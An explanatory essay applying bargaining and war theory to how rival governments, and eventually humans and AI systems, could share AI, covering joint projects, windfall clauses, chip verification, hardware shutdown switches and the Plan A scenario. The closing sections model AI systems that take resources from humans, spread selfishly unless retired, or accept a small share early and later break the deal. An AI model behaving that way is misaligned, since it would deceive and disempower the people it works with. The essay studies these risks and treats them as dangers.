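The result could help the overconfident rivals whom no simple split would satisfy. Suppose two sides each feel 90 per cent sure of winning a fight that would destroy a fifth of the prize. Each expects fighting to yield 0.72 of the prize's value, and it may be impossible to divide the prize so that both get that much. But if they disagree as strongly about some event they can both observe, they could bet the whole prize on it. Each would value that bet at 0.9 and prefer it to fighting.

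### After the bet

Alice and Bob both accept the bet because each thinks the other is probably wrong. An outsider who considers red and green equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each of them, less than the 20 each would get by sharing. The policy is efficient by the owners' own beliefs, but one of them is certain to lose the bet and regret it.

If the cake is green, Alice gets nothing, whereas an even split would have given her 20. She might then prefer to fight, because a fight with even odds that destroyed a fifth of the value would be worth 12 to her. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts could help only if the owners still honour them after the bets are settled.

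A smaller bet would make that easier. Suppose the robot can cut the cake anywhere, and the cake's value follows the curve used earlier, with *k* = 0.585 so that half is worth 20. The loser would need about 21 per cent of the cake to be as well off as in a fight. The winner's 79 per cent would be worth 26, so each would expect about 24.7 beforehand. That is less than the 27 expected from the full bet but more than the 20 from an even split. The loser would also have no reason to fight.

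The theorem assumes that each owner knows what the other believes. It does not cover owners who keep some control of events after building the system, a case Critch and Russell leave to future research. This could matter a great deal between states, because a country that gained weight whenever its forecast of a border crisis came true would have a reason to start one. Rivals would therefore need to bet on events that neither can easily cause.

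The theorem also doesn't determine the initial weights. An efficient policy exists for any starting weights, including weights that give A everything. The owners still have to bargain over them, and a stronger side will demand more. Critch hopes that better ways to share a system will make nations less likely to race to build separate ones. The theorem shows that sharing can be worth more to them than it would be under fixed weights, but not that it will be worth more than winning the race.

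### Joint projects

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private project. He estimates that one training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. The investment would total hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could afford.

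Compute loses value when divided, which favours a joint project. Five countries that each have 5 per cent of the world's compute might be unable to train frontier models separately, but together they would have about as much as Google. They could train one model, and each country could then run copies on its own chips.

Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by a large company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would be the main incentive to join. His argument depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of compute in one place. He says the argument would be much weaker if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites.

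The partners would still have to divide control. If each of five partners could veto any use, and each approved 90 per cent of proposals independently of the others, only 59 per cent would pass, and with ten partners only 35 per cent would. Majority voting would let more proposals through, but a partner could then see its own model used for something it opposed. Letting partners veto only a few kinds of use, such as attacks on a partner, would protect them without stopping most work.

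The United States would lead Belfield's project, so smaller partners would probably get more access than control. The project would begin without China, since agreements with adversaries come in the last of its five phases. Beijing might see the first four phases as a better-funded American project. Allies would be less likely to race each other, but the race between the United States and China could become more intense.

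He would combine the project with an international agency that checks whether countries follow safety rules and helps share AI's benefits. Countries that did not follow the rules could not import advanced chips. A country outside the joint project could therefore get chips and some of the benefits in return for accepting inspections, but it would have no vote on how the project used its models.

### Promises to share exceptional profits

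Dividing income can be simpler than dividing control. Under a windfall clause, an AI company promises to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. The company pays nothing unless its profits pass that threshold, so it may agree more readily before it knows whether they will.

How a promise to give away profits affects a race depends on who gets the money. Suppose two equal companies compete for $100 billion in profits, and each promises to give away $40 billion if it wins. In the standard contest model, each company spends a quarter of the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs.

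| Who gets the $40 billion | Winner keeps | Loser gets | Each spends | Each expects after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | $100 billion | $0 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| The public | $60 billion | $0 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| The losing company | $60 billion | $40 billion | $5 billion | $45 billion |

Giving the money to the public reduces spending because there is less to win, but it leaves both companies worse off than if they had made no promise. They would need another reason to agree, such as pressure from governments or concern for their reputation. Giving it to the loser reduces spending much more and benefits both companies, but the public gets nothing.

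OpenAI's original structure worked somewhat like a windfall clause. It capped investors' profits and gave anything above the cap to the nonprofit that founded the company. In October 2025, a restructuring replaced the cap with a 26 per cent stake for the nonprofit, according to Ámbito. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cap had let investors keep a total of $100 billion. If profits totalled $100 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap and $26 billion from the stake. At $1 trillion, it would get $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion from the stake. The stake is worth more if profits are below about $135 billion, so the nonprofit gained in ordinary outcomes but gave up most of its claim on exceptional profits.

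A party that receives income without control has no say over who can use the system, whether anyone can use it in weapons, or when to shut it down. The party also relies on the operator to report profits honestly and keep paying. An investor may tolerate these problems, but they are much more serious for a state that fears the system's owner.

In the earlier example of two governments, each valued an even chance of winning the race at 50 points. Receiving all the wealth from its rival's AI would be worth only 30 points to a government, so it would rather race. Half the wealth and a veto that reliably kept the system from threatening its safety would together be worth 61 points, so it would prefer that to racing.

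## Why agreed shares break down, and what could hold them

A government that stops racing in exchange for half the wealth and a veto has to believe that it will still have both in ten years. A rival that grows stronger may later demand more. Whether that prospect leads to war depends on how much stronger the rival will become and how much a war would destroy.

### When one side is growing stronger

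Suppose A and B share a goal that yields benefits worth 1 every year. A would win a war today with probability *p*, but from next year that probability will be *p* + *D*. A war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the benefits, and the winner keeps the rest. If B fights now, its expected benefit is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a year.

If B waits, A can offer it everything this year, but from next year A can demand (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*), because it could expect that much from fighting. B would be left with the remainder. If both sides are very patient, one good year hardly matters to B, so it fights now if

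(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + *D*)(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

This is Powell's condition for preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its position gets worse. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits (*d* = 0.2), B fights when A's chance of winning will rise by more than 0.25, for example from 50 to 80 per cent. If war destroys half (*d* = 0.5), B never fights, because the rise, *D*, would have to be more than 1. If the odds are even today, A's chance can rise by at most 0.5, so B won't start a war that destroys a third or more of the benefits.

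A would also lose from this war, but because of the commitment problem, B cannot rely on any promise of better terms.

Less patient sides have more room for a deal, because A can give B a larger share of the benefits before the balance of power shifts. Suppose each year's benefits are worth 90 per cent of the previous year's. If A's chance of winning a war jumped from 0.5 to 0.9 after one year, B would still fight. If it rose to 0.9 by 0.05 a year over eight years, they could avoid a war. A would accept as little as 4 per cent of the benefits in the first year because it could expect much more later. Slower growth in A's strength is therefore safer, but only if B values what it receives in the meantime, and a very patient B would care mainly about how strong A eventually becomes.

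### Shares that create power

Sometimes the agreement itself shifts the balance of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that gives its holder a military advantage. Compute is similar, because a country can use its share to design weapons, break into networks or build better AI. Revenue can also buy military power, but usually more slowly.

Suppose that a side with a share *x* of the world's compute would win a war with probability

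*x*³ / (*x*³ + (1 − *x*)³).

A side with half of the compute has an even chance of winning a war, and a side with 60 per cent has a 77 per cent chance. If war would destroy a fifth of the compute's value, a side with half can expect 40 per cent of the original value from fighting, so it has no reason to start. A side with 60 per cent can expect 62 per cent, so it would gain on average, as would a side with any share between about 58 and 78 per cent. An even split would be safe in this example, but a side whose share rose above 58 per cent could gain by threatening war. If the formula used squares instead of cubes, no share would make fighting worthwhile. The result therefore depends heavily on how strongly compute affects military power.

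Powell describes a model by Fearon in which concessions make the side that receives them stronger. Fearon found that the two sides never fight as long as a small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and its rival gives in each time rather than fight. This avoids war, but the side that yields may end up with very little.

The result changes if a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in the other side's strength. If the side demanding more also dictates the terms, even a small jump can cause a war between patient rivals. If the side being asked to yield dictates the terms, it keeps more of what is saved by avoiding war, and Powell calculates that the jump must then be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause one, or 0.25 when *d* is 0.2.

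If a country needs 100,000 linked chips to train a frontier model, the shipment that takes it from 90,000 to 100,000 may worry its rival far more than any earlier shipment of the same size.

### The cost of guarding a share

Rivals may also have to spend heavily to keep their agreed shares. Suppose two evenly matched sides each hold half of a goal and each spend a fraction *m* of the goal's value every year on deterring the other. Peace is worth 0.5 − *m* to each side. War is worth 0.5(1 − *d*), with no *m* subtracted because the winner no longer needs to deter anyone. Both would rather fight if 2*m* is greater than *d*.

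When *d* is 0.2 and each side spends 8 per cent on deterrence, peace is worth 0.42 to each and war 0.40. If each has to spend 12 per cent, peace is worth only 0.38, less than war. Peace is even harder to keep if arming for a surprise attack gives a side an advantage. A side that could raise its chance of winning to 55 per cent this way would expect 0.44 from attacking, so it would attack even if deterrence required only 8 per cent.

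President Eisenhower considered this problem in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell points out that Eisenhower apparently expected deterrence to work but worried about paying for it for so long.

Leaders may prefer war even when a settlement would be better for their country. In another of Powell's models, the party in power takes most of the country's benefits, and winning a war improves its chance of staying in power. Suppose the ruling party in A gets 80 per cent of the country's benefits in office and 20 per cent out of it. It has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power if it settles and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the goal. The country as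 a whole would gain from any settlement that gave it more than 48 per cent of the goal, but the party would demand at least 71 per cent. B would concede at most 68 per cent, so A and B would fight.

### Three claimants

With three claimants, a split can fail even if nobody grows stronger. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of a goal, and any two of them can impose a new split on the other. A and B could take half each and leave C with nothing. C could then offer A two-thirds and keep a third, which is better for both of them. B would then have nothing, so it could offer C an even split, and C would accept because half is more than a third.

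Any split can be overturned in this way, because at least one claimant holds something that the other two could take and divide. If overturning a split destroys part of the goal, equal thirds are the hardest to overturn. Any two claimants already hold two-thirds between them, so they gain only if the change destroys less than a third of the goal. With shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the two smaller claimants hold only half between them, so they could gain from any change that destroys less than half of the goal.

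Three states that ran a joint AI project by majority vote would have this problem. They could require all three to approve any change in the shares, but then any one of them could also block a necessary change.

### What rivals hide

Private information can prevent a deal over a goal that the sides could easily divide. Suppose B does not know whether A has a 40 or an 80 per cent chance of winning, and thinks both equally likely. If *d* is 0.2, a weak A would accept 0.32 of the goal, while a strong A would insist on 0.64. B could offer 0.64, avoid any risk of war and keep 0.36.

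B could also offer 0.32. A weak A would accept, leaving B with 0.68, but a strong A would fight, leaving B with an average of 0.16. B therefore expects 0.42 from the low offer, and will accept an even chance of war to avoid conceding too much. B would make the safe offer only if it thought A was more than about 62 per cent likely to be strong.

Better information would prevent that war, but it does not always help. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. Days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if he really wanted to annex land in the East. Earlier concessions had left open whether Hitler could be satisfied.

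### Handing over a share in instalments

If a large concession would shift the balance suddenly, the sides can sometimes divide it into smaller ones. A country could send chips to its rival every month and stop if the rival broke the agreement. This also gives the rival something to lose. If the rival valued cheating at 0.1 and each remaining shipment at 0.02, it would keep the agreement as long as more than five shipments remained.

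A schedule with a known last shipment therefore becomes weaker towards the end. An open-ended arrangement, such as replacing old chips every year, would keep its value for longer. But instalments cannot remove a real threshold. If one shipment makes frontier training possible, smaller shipments only delay the moment when the rival can do it.

A rising side, by contrast, should pay its rival early, because it has the most reason to refuse payments that fall due after it has become stronger. But an early payment in compute may itself shift the balance of power.

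### Checking and enforcing limits

Most proposals to divide AI by agreement depend on verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to locate chips. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but governments would have to let them in. Mechanisms built into chips could report the chips' location remotely, which would require fewer visits but more advanced technology.

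Verifiers also need to know what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps that record data moving between machines. Verifiers would check random samples of these records on computers with no connection to outside networks, which would limit what they could learn or leak. The system is meant to show whether chips are training a model or running one, and whether they are running only approved models. If it worked, rivals could divide compute by use with much less fear that the share meant for serving customers would secretly be used for training.

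Random checks can catch small violations. If one record in 1,000 reveals forbidden training, checking 3,000 records at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. These checks can't detect training on undeclared chips, which leave no records to sample.

Detection deters cheating only if the cheater then loses something. Suppose a side gains 0.3 from a successful violation and loses 0.2 if caught. It will cheat unless the chance of detection is above 60 per cent. If its rival would rather ignore a violation than end the agreement, even certain detection will not deter the cheating.

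Some limits are harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Governments may let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre but not inside a drone. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions would face the same obstacles.

Chips could also enforce limits themselves. Under a design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor would sit alongside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and block work that broke agreed rules. Two governments could configure the processors so that changing the rules required approval from both. Neither government would have to wait for an inspector's report or decide whether to punish a violation.

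If rivals could also shut down each other's chips, they would have less to gain from war. Suppose a war destroyed a fifth of the goal, and compute made up half of what remained. If both sides' chips stopped working, the winner would keep 0.4 of the goal instead of 0.8, and *d* would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. By Powell's condition, no shift in strength would then justify a preventive war.

A shutdown switch could also be used for blackmail, and a mistake or a hacker might trigger it. Governments would have to trust whoever designed and made the secure processors, and China already hesitates to rely on American chips. Existing chips would need new hardware or have to stay outside the system.

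### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, combined many of these remedies in a detailed scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and find the existing ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed to the plan, they could locate about 98.5 per cent of existing chips by using customer records and spotting large data centres. They would move those chips to monitored sites, which each side's auditors could inspect. Other auditors at the factories would make sure new chips went there too.

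| Period | What the two governments do |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Declare their compute, pause new training runs and negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Allow stronger models under a shared limit that they raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it for safety research |
| Around 2040 | Allow superintelligence if they are confident they can make it safe |

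*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* puts the declaration and the pause before the long negotiations. This order would limit how much the balance of power could shift during bargaining, when preventive war is a danger. But each side would have to reveal its compute before knowing the final terms.

Developers would have to publish their research methods, including how they design and train models, but conversations with customers would stay private. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says this would let other companies and countries catch up. The United States would give up its lead in algorithms in exchange for securing some of its existing advantage in compute. Other countries would get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

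The plan also limits how far the two economies can grow apart. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. Both governments would therefore restrict AI-driven growth to zones that each could monitor.

If the agreement collapsed, the rivals would have far more compute than when they signed it. Kokotajlo thinks they might have 10 or even 100 times as much as they would have used in the original race, so the next race would be faster. The plan therefore makes new compute easy to destroy. Each side could control switches that disabled the other's new chips, or the two could build data centres in exposed places, with American centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then return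 both to roughly the amount of compute they started with.

This threat could make fighting less attractive by raising *d*, but only if attacking first brings little advantage. Suppose a side's chance of winning is *p* + *f* if it attacks first and *p* − *f* if its rival does. Powell shows that patient rivals can find no stable split if

2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

When *d* is 0.2, the agreed shares fail if *f* is more than 0.125. If each side can always destroy the other's compute in response to an attack, *f* should be small and *d* large. If a surprise attack could disable the rival's switches first, the same arrangement could encourage an attack.

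Hidden compute is another weak point. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to use them to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That estimate depends on slower progress in algorithms. If the compute needed to train a given model kept halving every eight months, then in about four years the hidden chips could train a model that would take all of the country's chips today. Publishing research would help a secret project keep up with the latest methods, but it would also help outsiders notice dangerous ones.

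A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed restricting AI research and publication instead, with American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's labs. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could use it secretly. Neither version could rely on counting chips if a small, hidden cluster were enough to build superintelligence.

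### Would both governments accept it?

Even if the technical system could work, governments may not agree to use it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A attracts Beijing by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He adds that verification can show whether each side is keeping its promises, but it cannot create a bargaining range if one side finds the distribution unacceptable.

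His objection is strongest if the two governments disagree about who is winning. Suppose again that Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and Beijing puts its own at 50 per cent. If a goal keeps its value when divided, Washington would demand 0.8(1 − *d*) of it and Beijing would demand 0.5(1 − *d*). Both demands can be met only if *d* is at least about 0.23. A deal would be possible if both governments thought racing would destroy a quarter of what they wanted, but not if they thought it would destroy a tenth.

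Kokotajlo thinks the losses from racing could be much larger. He believes humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, and he fears a world war or a dictatorship. Friedman replies to this kind of argument that Chinese leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI they control to an international system that exposed sensitive research and limited the Communist Party's power. If so, persuading them that AI is dangerous would not be enough.

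Kokotajlo responded to a similar concern in his interview with 80,000 Hours, without mentioning Friedman. He agreed that sharing algorithms would be a serious concession to China, and said this was partly why Beijing might accept. He also pointed out that the United States would keep its compute lead, and that the two governments could add or remove concessions until both were satisfied. This answers the objection to one set of terms but doesn't show that any set would satisfy both governments.

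The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* suggests that China may not think it needs a deal. American models may be about eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and many other areas. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. That change would help only if at least one government worries about losing and the other still prefers a deal to keeping its lead.

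The same essay objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what the two countries should ban. In one episode, American regulators want to stop a Chinese company from developing a model that learns on the job, and the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees. If other countries could vote, Washington and Beijing would both risk being outvoted. Without such a vote, their main alternative to agreement would be destroying each other's compute. The Plan A author replied that even an improvised process with open research and a mutual threat would be better than today's race, and invited better proposals.

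A mutual threat works less well if the damage is uneven. In the comments below the essay, its author suggested that China might rely less on AI chips than the United States and so gain relative power if everyone lost their compute. A nuclear attack also has clear warning signs, such as a missile launch on radar. Experts would disagree much more about whether an AI project was about to run out of control.

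Friedman expects other countries to be obstacles too. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have some influence over chips or data centres and would want something in return for cooperating. Canada and Mongolia might not want to host infrastructure designed to let foreign powers destroy it. He also notes that the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide verification in about three years, although by the project's own assessment some essential work has not begun or is behind schedule.

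The AI Futures Project does not claim the plan is likely. 80,000 Hours reports that the team gives something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, while Friedman cites individual estimates of 3 to 15 per cent. He also cites the team's estimate of a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 6 per cent. A benefit promised for the tenth year would then be worth only about half as much as a certain one, so much of the deal's value would have to come from its early terms.

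A complete halt would avoid some disputes about how to share new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban dangerous research while leaving current AI applications available. But the two governments would still have to agree on the limits, and both would give up the chance to win. Plan A raises the concern that a permanent pause would eventually collapse and that secret projects would have more time to succeed.

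Others would start with a much smaller agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable and recommends talks limited to extreme risks. It sees an opportunity because Chinese researchers have begun to take these risks more seriously. Friedman would also start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that each side could reverse. Such steps would leave most of the competition in place, but a failure would do less damage. Kokotajlo himself now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

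### Simulating a war instead of fighting it

AI systems might one day bargain for governments or for themselves. One proposal is that they simulate the conflict they would otherwise fight and honour the result. This would destroy nothing, and it would work like a lottery whose odds depended on the two sides' real strength.

Each side could give a secure program confidential data about its forces without revealing the data to its rival. By running a simulation, the program might then settle disputes that arise because the sides disagree about their chances. But in the earlier example, where B does not know whether A is weak or strong, B would refuse because it expects an average of 0.40 from a simulation and 0.42 from making a low offer and risking war. A would gain at least 0.08 from the simulation whether it was weak or strong, so it could persuade B to agree with a side payment worth 0.05.

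The proposal assumes that both sides supply honest data and that the simulation is accurate. A side could invent forces it didn't have, and nobody has much experience of war with advanced AI to base a simulation on. The proposal also assumes that the loser will comply. AI systems might make more reliable promises than people if they could inspect each other's code and confirm that the loser would accept defeat. But a government could replace its AI system after losing, unless hardware or some other outside control prevented this.

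A simulation would not end the arms race either. Each side's forces would still determine its odds of winning, so both would still have a reason to build more. Simulations could also make settlements less stable. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and a war would destroy a fifth of the goal. A then expects 0.48 of the goal from fighting, less than the 0.5 it gets from an even split, so it will keep the split. But a simulation destroys nothing, so A would expect 0.6 from one and would demand it. The rivals could limit this by agreeing to honour only one simulation for each dispute, but A would then have to keep that promise after becoming stronger.

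### When AI is one of the claimants

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models humans and AI systems as two sides dividing the world's resources, and asks when humans would be at least as well off as they were before AI. Bargaining does not ensure this, because it guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed, and a powerful AI could make that outcome very bad for humans.

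In the model, humans with a share *x* of resources have a payoff of

1 − e^(−*sx*),

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and *s* is 1, so their payoff is 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 10, they need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still pay them for their work. Suppose it would lose half of its productivity unless they received at least 5 per cent of resources. If it had all the bargaining power, it would give them exactly 5 per cent. Their payoff would be 0.39, down from 0.63 before AI. They would still accept if a breakdown would leave them with only 0.06, a tenth of what they had before AI. Both sides would prefer this deal to a breakdown, but humans would be worse off than if AI had never existed.

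If the AI no longer needed humans, they could secure a tenth of resources only if they could do damage worth more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. As the AI became more productive, the same damage would be a smaller fraction of its output, so humans would have less leverage.

Humans could also do well if the AI cared about them. Suppose it no longer needs them, has all the bargaining power and gives some weight to their payoff alongside its own goal. With *s* at 10, Mohseni's formulas imply that for humans to do well, this weight must be about 73 per cent if a unit of resources yields 10 units of the AI's goal, 96 per cent if it yields 100, and 99.6 per cent if it yields 1,000. The required weight rises because the AI finds more use for resources while humans' use of them stays the same. If *s* rose as fast as the AI's yield, the weight would stay at about 73 per cent. The exact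 percentages depend on how one measures the two payoffs.

Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will depend less on humans as it becomes more capable. New kinds of human work could keep it dependent. He also cites Barnett's counterargument that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Salib and Goldstein, whom he also cites, propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts so that both sides gain from repeated trade. Their proposal excludes the most capable systems, which might neither need humans nor have reason to fear them.

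Even an AI population that started out caring about humans might stop doing so. Mohseni finds that if systems that kept more resources for themselves spread faster, the others would last only while people or institutions reliably penalised the selfish ones, for example by retiring them or refusing to buy their services.

Powell's problem of shifting power also applies here. Humans would have the most leverage while AI still needed them, and a system that expected to outgrow that need might at first accept a very small share, as A did when it took 4 per cent of the benefits. The system's willingness to sign would therefore be poor evidence that it would keep the agreement later.
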